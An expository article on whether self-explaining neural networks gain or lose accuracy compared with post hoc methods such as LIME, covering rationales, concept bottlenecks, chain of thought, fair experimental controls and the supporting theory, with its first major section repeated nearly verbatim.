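# Self-explaining models versus post hoc explanations: when built-in explanation helps and when it hurts task performance

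## Built-in and after-the-fact explanations, and how their effect on accuracy is measured

A neural network learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of training examples. A person can learn almost nothing from the weights about why a particular input led to a particular output, and people who act on such outputs in medicine, lending or criminal justice often want a reason. Researchers have found two broad ways to supply one. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a model after training, without changing the model. A *self-explaining model* produces an explanation of its own prediction, as part of its architecture or its output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for self-explaining designs, including "ante-hoc", "explainable-by-design" and "built-in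 explanations".

A post hoc method cannot alter a model's accuracy. Building an explanation into the model changes its network, its training or both, which may raise or lower its accuracy.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One of its questions, used as an example throughout, is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". An annotator justified "have fun" by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This is a *free-text explanation*, written in ordinary sentences. Annotators also highlighted the words in the question that they thought justified the answer. These words form a *rationale*, a subset of the input offered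 as the explanation.

### Explaining a finished model

Take a *plain model*, a network that has learned only to choose the answer, and suppose it gives "have fun" a probability of 0.8. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), would explain this choice by experiment. It first represents the question as a list of twelve ones, one for each word. It then makes many damaged copies by switching randomly chosen words to zero, feeds each copy to the fixed model and records the probability of "have fun". One copy might lack "friends", another "hamburger" and "trying". Copies close to the original count for more. A copy $z$ at distance $D$ from the original $x$ gets the weight

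$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ might be the cosine distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the recorded probabilities by minimising

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed model, $z'$ is the copy's list of ones and zeros, and at most $K$ words can have a nonzero weight. If the probability drops to 0.5 whenever "friends" is missing but barely changes when "while" is missing, "friends" gets a large positive weight. The explanation is a short list of such words, and LIME repeats this process for each answer it explains.

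This takes computation, but only after the model has made its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction using 5,000 samples, where the forest had 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction by an image network. They also concede that if the model behaves very irregularly even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

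The procedure only queries $f$ and leaves its weights unchanged. The model therefore gives every test question the same answer as before, so its accuracy does not change. No experiment is needed to show this. The same is true of post hoc methods that use gradients or Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among the parts of the input). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such methods apply broadly without retraining the model.

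People can act on what a post hoc explanation reveals. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting" and "Host". Users with no machine learning expertise then greatly improved a classifier for this kind of data by choosing words to remove, but the improvement came from retraining, which produces a different model.

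### Building the explanation in

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu's 2020 doctoral thesis, describes a self-explaining model as two connected modules, a predictor and an explanation generator. The ways of connecting them differ most in what information the predictor receives. A predictor that receives only part of the question can lose accuracy for that reason alone, however good the explanation is.

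| Wiring | Order of computation | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Select words, then predict | input → selected words → answer | the selected words only |
| Explain-then-predict, explanation alone | input → explanation → answer | the explanation, plus any answer choices |
| Explain-then-predict, input kept | input → explanation; input and explanation → answer | the full input and the explanation |
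| Predict-then-explain | input → answer; input and answer → explanation | the full input |
| Joint training | input → answer and explanation, with shared weights | the full input |
| Concept bottleneck | input → named concepts → answer | the concept values only |

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the standard model of word selection. A generator reads the whole text and marks each word 1 or 0, and an encoder predicts from the marked words alone. The two learn together by minimising

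$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises every selected word, and the third penalises gaps in the selection, which favours unbroken phrases. The generator gets no labels showing which words are right. On the hamburger question, it might keep "hamburger with friends" and drop "what are people trying to do". Even a better selection would be incomplete, because the question doesn't include the fact that a meal with friends is usually a good time. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use this question to argue that reasoning tasks need free text to fill such gaps.

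*Explain-then-predict* systems write the explanation first, but researchers have used the name for two different designs. In the pipeline that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, one network writes an explanation and a second network receives that explanation and the three answer choices, without the question. The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is enough to pick "have fun", but many explanations are not enough to pick an answer. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) give an example in *e-SNLI*, which studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. "A woman is a person" can correctly support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the two sentences it refers to. In the design that Rajani and colleagues used, the second network also receives the question. They fine-tuned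 GPT, a pretrained language model, to write the explanation, and then gave BERT, another pretrained network, the question, the explanation and each answer choice in turn.

*Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, has the same structure within a single model. In Sun's notation, the model first samples a reasoning trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then an answer from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$, so the question $x$ is available at both steps. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to raise accuracy. The control is *direct answering*, in which the model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

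*Predict-then-explain* reverses the order. One model reads the full question and chooses "have fun", and a second writes a justification from the question and that choice. If the two share no weights, the first is a plain model, and adding the second, like applying LIME, does not change its accuracy.

Joint training ties the two together. Camburu and colleagues used one encoder to turn a pair of sentences into a vector, from which a classifier predicts the label and a decoder writes the explanation, with the predicted label as its first word. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

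$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the explanation drops out, leaving the plain model. The classifier works from the full input and finishes before the decoder starts, so the explanation written at test time cannot affect the label. Explaining can therefore affect accuracy only through the weights that the two tasks share during training. The same is true of the joint model of Wiegreffe and colleagues, in which a single network writes its answer, such as "have fun", then the word "explanation", then the explanation itself.

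Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Selected words meet this criterion, but a sentence that a joint model generates after its answer does not, even though the model is self-explaining in the ordinary sense.

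The remaining wiring sends the prediction through a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-named attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into concept values and $f$ turns those values into the answer. In their knee x-ray example, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is an arthritis grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the model recalculates the grade. A bottleneck for the hamburger question would need a list of attributes such as "social occasion" or "concerns flavour", and the predictor could not use anything missing from the list.

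Two things loosen this constraint. Some hybrid designs add a side channel that lets unnamed features bypass the concepts, which Gao and colleagues describe as trading some of the explanation's fidelity for better performance. Also, if $g$ and $f$ are trained together, the concept values can encode information about the answer that the named concepts do not express. This is called *leakage*, and an accurate bottleneck model may owe some of its accuracy to it.

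### What makes a fair control

The *accuracy difference* is the self-explaining model's task score minus the plain model's, usually in percentage points. A positive difference means that the self-explaining model did better, unless the score measures error, in which case the sign is reversed. Choosing the plain model is harder than calculating the difference. Ideally, both models would use the same pretrained network, data and amount of computation, and the comparison would cover several training runs of each.

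Published comparisons often fail to meet the first condition. Rajani and colleagues compared BERT alone with BERT supplied with explanations by GPT. The system with explanations had a second network, did more computation and could draw on what GPT had learned in its own pretraining, so a gain cannot be credited entirely to explaining. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same network, the 220-million-parameter T5-Base, for every model they trained, and found that joint training on commonsense questions lowered accuracy. Their pipeline, however, needs two copies of T5-Base, 440 million parameters in all, which if anything should favour the pipeline.

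Data are harder to equalise, because human explanations are extra data. Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their word selector no rationale labels, so it trained on the same data as the plain model. Koh and colleagues, whose method requires concept labels, trained several controls. Their "standard" model has the same narrow layer as the bottleneck model but ignores the concept labels. A "no bottleneck" version removes the narrow layer. A "multitask" version learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its main prediction does not have to pass through them. Comparing the standard and multitask models shows how much the extra labels help, and comparing the multitask and bottleneck models shows how much accuracy is lost by forcing the prediction through the concepts. A comparison with only a plain model would combine the two effects, and one could hide the other.

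Computation matters most for chain of thought. A model that writes 200 words before answering runs its network hundreds of times more than one that answers directly. Direct answering might gain some of the same advantage if it used as much computation, for instance by generating many answers and taking the most common one. Tuning also uses computation. Camburu and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose their joint model from nine values of $\alpha$ and four decoder sizes, and the plain model has neither setting to tune. I expect this to slightly favor the joint model in the comparison.

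## Built-in and after-the-fact explanations, and how their effect on accuracy is measured

A neural network learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match a set of training examples. A person can learn almost nothing from the finished weights about why an input led to an output, and people who act on such outputs in medicine, lending or criminal justice often want a reason along with the answer. Researchers have found two broad ways to supply one. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method, applied to a trained model without changing it. A *self-explaining model* explains its own predictions, as part of its architecture or its output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for self-explaining designs, including "ante-hoc", "explainable-by-design" and "built-in explanations".

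A post hoc method cannot change a model's accuracy, but building an explanation into the model may raise or lower it, because doing so changes the network, its training or both.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". An annotator justified "have fun" by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." An explanation like this, written in ordinary sentences, is called a *free-text explanation*. Annotators also highlighted the words in the question that they thought justified the answer. A subset of the input offered as the explanation is called a *rationale*.

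### Explaining a finished model

Take a *plain model*, a network that has learned only to choose the answer, and suppose it gives "have fun" a probability of 0.8. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), would explain this choice by experiment. It first represents the question as a list of twelve ones, one for each word. It then makes many damaged copies by switching randomly chosen words to zero, feeds each copy to the fixed model and records the probability of "have fun". One copy might lack "friends", another "hamburger" and "trying". Copies close to the original count for more. A copy $z$ at distance $D$ from the original $x$ gets the weight

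$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ might be the cosine distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the recorded probabilities by minimising

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed model, $z'$ is the copy's list of ones and zeros, and at most $K$ words can have a nonzero weight. If the probability drops to 0.5 whenever "friends" is missing and hardly changes when "while" is missing, "friends" gets a large positive weight. The explanation is a short list of such words.

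Post hoc explanations take computation, but only after the model has made its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain, using 5,000 samples, one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by an image network. They concede that if the model behaves very irregularly even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

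The procedure only queries $f$ without changing its weights, so $f$ gives every test question the same answer as before and its accuracy does not change. This follows from the construction and needs no experiment. The same is true of post hoc methods that use gradients or Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among the parts of the input). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such methods apply broadly without retraining the model.

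People can act on what a post hoc explanation reveals. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either topic. With LIME's help, people with no expertise in machine learning greatly improved a classifier trained on the same collection of newsgroup posts. The improvement came from changing the inputs and retraining, which produces a different model.

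### Building the explanation in

In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) describes a self-explaining model as two connected modules, a predictor and an explanation generator. The ways of connecting them differ most in what input the predictor receives. A predictor that receives only part of the question can lose accuracy for that reason alone, however good the explanation is.

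| Wiring | Order of computation | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Select words, then predict | input → selected words → answer | the selected words only |
| Explain-then-predict, explanation alone | input → explanation → answer | the explanation, plus any answer choices |
| Explain-then-predict, input kept | input → explanation; input and explanation → answer | the full input and the explanation |
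| Predict-then-explain | input → answer; input and answer → explanation | the full input |
| Joint training | input → answer and explanation, with shared weights | the full input |
| Concept bottleneck | input → named concepts → answer | the concept values only |

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early and influential model of word selection. A generator reads the whole text and marks each word 1 or 0, and an encoder predicts from the marked words alone. The two learn together by minimising

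$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error, the second is a penalty for each word selected, and the third is a penalty for gaps between selected words, which favours unbroken phrases. The generator isn't told which words are right. On the hamburger question, it might keep "hamburger with friends" and drop "what are people trying to do". Even a better selection would be incomplete, because the question doesn't state that a meal with friends is usually a good time. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use this same question to argue that reasoning tasks need free text to fill such gaps.

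*Explain-then-predict* systems write the explanation first, and they come in two quite different designs. In the pipeline that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, one network writes an explanation and a second network receives that explanation and the three answer choices, but not the question. The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is enough to pick "have fun", but other explanations don't give enough information to pick an answer. In *e-SNLI*, a study of natural language inference (the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) point out that "A woman is a person" can correctly support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the two sentences it refers to. Rajani and colleagues kept the question in their design. They fine-tuned GPT, a pretrained language model,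 to write the explanation, then gave BERT, a second pretrained network, the question, the explanation and each answer choice in turn.

*Chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, has the same structure within a single model. In Sun's notation, the model first draws a reasoning trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$ and then an answer from $p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$, so it can use the question $x$ in both steps. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to raise accuracy. The control is *direct answering*, in which the model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

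*Predict-then-explain* reverses the order. One model reads the full question and chooses "have fun", and a second writes a justification from the question and that choice. If the two models share no weights, the first is a plain model, and adding the second does not change its accuracy, just as applying LIME would not.

Joint training ties the two together. Camburu and colleagues used one encoder to turn a pair of sentences into a vector, from which a classifier predicts the label and a decoder writes the explanation, with the predicted label as its first word. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

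$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the explanation drops out, leaving the plain model. The classifier uses the full input and finishes before the decoder starts, so the explanation generated at test time cannot affect the label. Explaining can therefore affect accuracy only through the weights that the two tasks share during training. This is also true of the joint model of Wiegreffe and colleagues, in which a single network generates an answer, such as "have fun", then the word "explanation", then the explanation itself.

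*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic only if its interpretable parts are part of the computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Words selected as an explanation meet this requirement, but a sentence that a joint model generates after its answer does not, even though the model is self-explaining in the ordinary sense.

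The remaining design sends the prediction through a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-named attributes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into concept values and $f$ turns those values into the answer. When they apply it to knee x-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is an arthritis grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. A bottleneck for the hamburger question would need a list of attributes such as "social occasion" or "concerns flavour", and the predictor could not use any information missing from the list.

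In practice, predictions can depend on more than the named concepts. Some hybrid designs add a side channel that lets unnamed features bypass the concepts, which Gao and colleagues describe as trading some structural fidelity for capability. If $g$ and $f$ are trained together, the concept values themselves can also encode information about the answer that the named concepts do not express. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it may account for some of a bottleneck model's accuracy.

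### What makes a fair control

The *accuracy difference* is the task score of the self-explaining model minus that of the plain model, usually in percentage points. A positive figure means the self-explaining model did better. If the score measures error, the sign flips. Choosing the plain model takes care. Ideally, both models would use the same pretrained network, data and amount of computation, and the comparison would cover several training runs of each.

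Published comparisons often do not meet the first condition. Rajani and colleagues compared BERT alone with BERT supplied with explanations by GPT. The explained system had a second network, did more computation and could use what GPT had learned in its own pretraining, so a gain cannot be attributed entirely to the explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same network, the 220-million-parameter T5-Base, for every model they trained, and found that joint training lowered accuracy on commonsense questions. Their pipeline still needs two copies of T5-Base, 440 million parameters in all, which if anything should give it an advantage.

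Data are harder to equalise, because human explanations are extra data. Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their word selector no rationale labels, so it learned from the same data as the plain model. Koh and colleagues' method requires concept labels, so they trained extra control models. Their "standard" model has the same narrow layer as the bottleneck model but is trained without the concept labels. A "no bottleneck" version removes the narrow layer. A "multitask" version learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its main prediction does not have to pass through them. Comparing the standard and multitask models shows the effect of the additional labels, and comparing the multitask and bottleneck models shows the accuracy lost by forcing the prediction through the concepts. If the bottleneck model were compared only with a plain model, a gain from the labels could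 hide a loss from the bottleneck, or the reverse.

Computation matters most for chain of thought, because a model that writes 200 words before answering runs its network a few hundred more times than one that answers directly. With the same amount of computation, direct answering might make up some of the difference in accuracy, for instance by taking the most common of many answers. Tuning also takes computation. Camburu and colleagues chose their joint model from nine values of $\alpha$ and four decoder sizes by its accuracy on validation data. The plain model has neither setting to tune, so the comparison probably favours the joint model slightly.

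Accuracy also varies by chance, because training usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples. A number called the *seed* fixes both. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard text tasks with five seeds each. On RTE, a small inference test, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across seeds (variance 18.22). On QQP, a much larger test of whether two questions mean the same thing, it was about a quarter of a point (variance 0.07). A two-point difference between single runs could therefore easily be due to chance on RTE, but is unlikely to be on QQP.

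The error bar that papers usually print reflects the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. This sampling error is about 1.5 points for a model that gets two-thirds of the answers right on the 950 validation questions in the first version of Rajani and colleagues' dataset, and about 0.4 points for one that gets five-sixths right on the 9,824 test pairs of e-SNLI. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran a single training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error. If that ratio held for commonsense questions, a gain of three points from one run of each model could easily be noise. Camburu and colleagues ran their main comparison with five seeds and gave standard deviations, and Koh and colleagues also reported the spread over seeds.

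### Choosing between the two

Camburu writes that if adding an explanation generator makes a network significantly worse at its task, one may prefer to keep the plain model and explain it post hoc. Joint training can also improve task performance, perhaps because the architecture provides useful guidance or because human explanations provide extra supervision. The self-explaining model is then both better at the task and able to explain its answers. Camburu gives two examples: sentiment analysis, where Lei and colleagues added a word selector without reducing performance, and commonsense question answering, where Rajani and colleagues reported an improvement. The sentiment example is better evidence about the effect of explaining itself, because the word selector used no additional data, while the commonsense system had both human explanations and a second pretrained network.

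The choice between built-in and after-the-fact explanations depends on faithfulness as well as accuracy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and *plausibility* as how convincing it looks to people. A related measure, *simulatability*, is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output. A generator that has learned from human explanations can write very plausible sentences that aren't guaranteed to be faithful. For example, a joint model may answer "have fun" and add a sensible remark about friends and good times when some other feature of the question decided the answer. In that case, a plain model with LIME might be the better choice even at equal accuracy, if LIME's list of words does better on tests of faithfulness.

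## Why explaining could raise or lower accuracy: the theory

A model that writes an explanation before its answer can draw that explanation only from the input and its own weights, both of which it could also use to answer directly. For example, a language model might write "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and then pick "have fun". The sentence adds no outside information, so it is puzzling that writing it could make the answer more accurate.

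Explaining could affect a model's accuracy in four ways. Human explanations may give a network extra supervision during training. An explanation may bring in knowledge that the network acquired in pretraining. Writing the explanation adds steps of computation before the answer. Requiring an explanation also narrows the set of models that training can produce, which can raise or lower accuracy.

### Information and its limits

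The puzzle rests on a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for an input $X$, an answer $Y$ and any function $t$ of the input:

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. After training, an explanation depends only on the input and any random sampling unrelated to the right answer, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does.

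Similarly, a network that predicts from an explanation alone, such as a few selected words or a set of concept values, cannot be more accurate than the best possible predictor on the full input, because generating the explanation and then predicting from it is itself one way of predicting from the full input. A predictor that receives both the input and the explanation need not lose any accuracy in principle, because it could ignore the explanation.

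This best possible predictor is an ideal, with unlimited computation and complete knowledge of how inputs relate to answers. Real networks fall short of it, and explaining can raise accuracy only by closing some of the gap. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so encryption leaves the mutual information with the opponent's plans unchanged. Nobody with ordinary resources can use that information until someone decrypts the messages. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of available predictors:

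$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach using $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. Decryption raises this usable information from roughly zero. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) resolve the same puzzle by limiting the observer's computation, and they point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information. A written explanation could similarly put what a question implies into a form that the answering step can use.

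Pretraining closes a different part of the gap between a real predictor and the ideal one. When GPT writes explanations for BERT, as in the system of Rajani and colleagues, the text can supply facts that BERT's weights do not contain. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the ideal predictor would already have those facts. When one model both explains and answers, it gains no knowledge from another network, so writing a fact down can help only by making it easier to use.

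A network that keeps the full input can still lose accuracy in practice. Xu and colleagues' theory assumes that the available predictors include ones that ignore the added explanation. A neural network can ignore it by setting some weights to zero, but training has to find those weights from limited data. The explanation may also mislead the network. Hase and Bansal (2021) note in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that human explanations for inference and question answering tend to reveal the label. A network trained on them can learn to copy that label. At test time it receives machine-written explanations instead, and it will copy the wrong label whenever they point to one.

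### When a pipeline breaks even

The loss is easiest to calculate for the pipeline in which the second network, the reader, receives the explanation without the input. Let $q$ be the probability that the explanation argues for the right label, $r$ the reader's accuracy when it does, and $s$ the reader's accuracy when it does not. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)\,s$$

and the pipeline matches a plain model of accuracy $p$ when

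$$q = \frac{p-s}{r-s}$$

Suppose that in natural language inference, which has three labels, $r = 0.97$, $s = 0.10$ and $p = 0.84$. Here $s$ is below the one-in-three chance level because an explanation that argues for a wrong label usually leads the reader to that label. The pipeline's accuracy equals $p$ when $q = 0.74/0.87$, or about 0.85. At $q = 0.90$ its accuracy is 88.3%, and at $q = 0.80$ it is 79.6%.

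If the generator's explanations support the correct label 84% of the time, which is the plain model's accuracy, the pipeline scores 83.1% because the reader adds a few errors. The pipeline moves the task into the generator without making it easier, since the generator must in effect select a label before it can write an explanation for it. To match the plain model, the generator must select labels slightly more accurately than that model does, while also learning to write sentences.

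The result also depends on how explanations fail. "A woman is a person" supports no particular label, and if every bad explanation were that vague, the reader would guess and $s$ would be about 0.33. The break-even value of $q$ would then fall to about 0.80. Also giving the reader the original sentences should raise $s$ further, because the reader could sometimes overrule a bad explanation. At $s = 0.50$, with $r$ unchanged, the pipeline breaks even at $q = 0.72$.

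The human explanations that a generator learns from are also imperfect. Camburu graded 1,000 e-SNLI explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.5% for entailment pairs, where annotators often gave only part of the argument. These errors do not limit $q$ to 90%, because a partial argument can still point to the right label, but a generator that imitates the annotators will probably leave out the same things.

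### Extra steps of computation

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so the number of sequential steps does not depend on the text's length. A transformer can take more sequential steps only by writing a token and reading it back in.

This matters for problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before. One example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles. A transformer that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time, while one that answers immediately has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

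*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate tokens affects what transformers can compute on an input of $n$ tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
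| Proportional to $n$ | Any process that updates a fixed set of states one symbol at a time, such as tracking the cups, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The difference between the first and third rows depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different classes, as complexity theorists usually assume. Tracking states in this way is among the hardest problems in NC¹, whose circuits can grow deeper with input size, but at most logarithmically. If the two classes were the same, fixed-depth circuits could track the cups too, and this argument for intermediate tokens would fail.

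Very short chains add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of tokens would help, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) has a proof that explains why. There are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, so a fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can check all of them in parallel. Padding tokens, which carry no content, do not add the missing depth either. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰ even with polynomially many of them.

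These theorems concern the worst case, while benchmarks measure average accuracy. A fixed-depth circuit might fail on a few rare inputs and still score 99%. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's *ceiling* as the best average accuracy that any such circuit can reach. It proves that a model cannot exceed this ceiling if filler text or a restatement of the question replaces its chain of thought, however the model was trained.

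They tested this on a mathematical version of the cup problem that uses the 60 even permutations of five objects. The ceiling on this task is no better than guessing. Small transformers that learned to write out the running result solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Transformers without a chain did well only on short inputs, though those with more layers handled longer inputs before they failed. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although He and colleagues chose the task because it is as serial as a task can be.

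The theory gives no reason to expect a similar gain on recognition tasks. Deciding whether a film review is positive does not take a long series of dependent steps, so a single pass may already come close to the best achievable accuracy. The hamburger question needs one everyday fact, and the annotator's explanation is nine words long. In the theory, a fixed number of extra tokens still counts as fixed depth. In a real network, a few extra passes might help on a short problem, but He and colleagues found that chains of bounded length helped less as inputs grew. When a joint model writes its explanation after its answer, the explanation adds no steps to producing the answer.

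A transformer may also fail to learn a computation that it can express. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, using an idealised form of attention and a modified form of normalisation, but not that training will find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues that the functions a transformer can learn to compute by chain of thought, and then apply correctly to longer inputs, are all in TC⁰. The theorem assumes a finite alphabet and standard ways of encoding position. A model could therefore gain from written reasoning on problems as long as those in its training data and lose much of the gain on longer ones.

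### A narrower set of models

Word selectors and concept bottlenecks restrict which functions a network can compute. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse such restrictions without defining interpretability. They suppose that some models in a set $\mathcal{H}$ are labelled interpretable, forming a subset $\mathcal{H}_I$, and that the learner picks the model in its set with the fewest training errors.

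The learner's error on new data has two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best model in the set, and it stays the same or rises when the set shrinks. The *estimation error* is the additional error from picking the wrong model because the data are limited. Its upper bound falls when the set shrinks, because fewer models can fit the training data by luck.

Suppose the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ has a 10% error rate and the best interpretable one has a 12% error rate. With little data, estimation error might add 6 percentage points for the full set and 1 point for the restricted set, so the interpretable model would have the lower error, 13% compared with 16%. With enough data, both additions shrink towards zero, and the interpretable model has the higher error, 12% compared with 10%. If the best interpretable model also had a 10% error rate, the restriction would not reduce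 accuracy when data is plentiful and could still improve it when data is scarce.

The bound on estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the set of models can fit. Dziugaite and colleagues caution that this is a worst-case bound and that a particular learned model may generalise much better. A large network may therefore already have little estimation error, leaving little to gain from restricting it to interpretable models. Their analysis also requires the set of interpretable models to be chosen independently of the training data. It treats interpretability as a property of whole models, which suits a concept bottleneck better than a sentence written to explain one prediction.

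Restricting a model to a readable form can also make training harder, even when an accurate readable rule exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, as in "(fever and cough) or (rash and not itching) or (headache)". Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn such a rule in that form. Polynomial time is enough if the algorithm may instead output an equivalent but much longer list of conditions.

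Whether an accurate interpretable model exists at all depends on the task. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose training error is almost as low as the best. They write it as

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the training error, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the set $\mathcal{F}$, and $\theta$ is the amount of extra error one will accept. If this set is large, it is more likely to include a simple model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to say when a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises: only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

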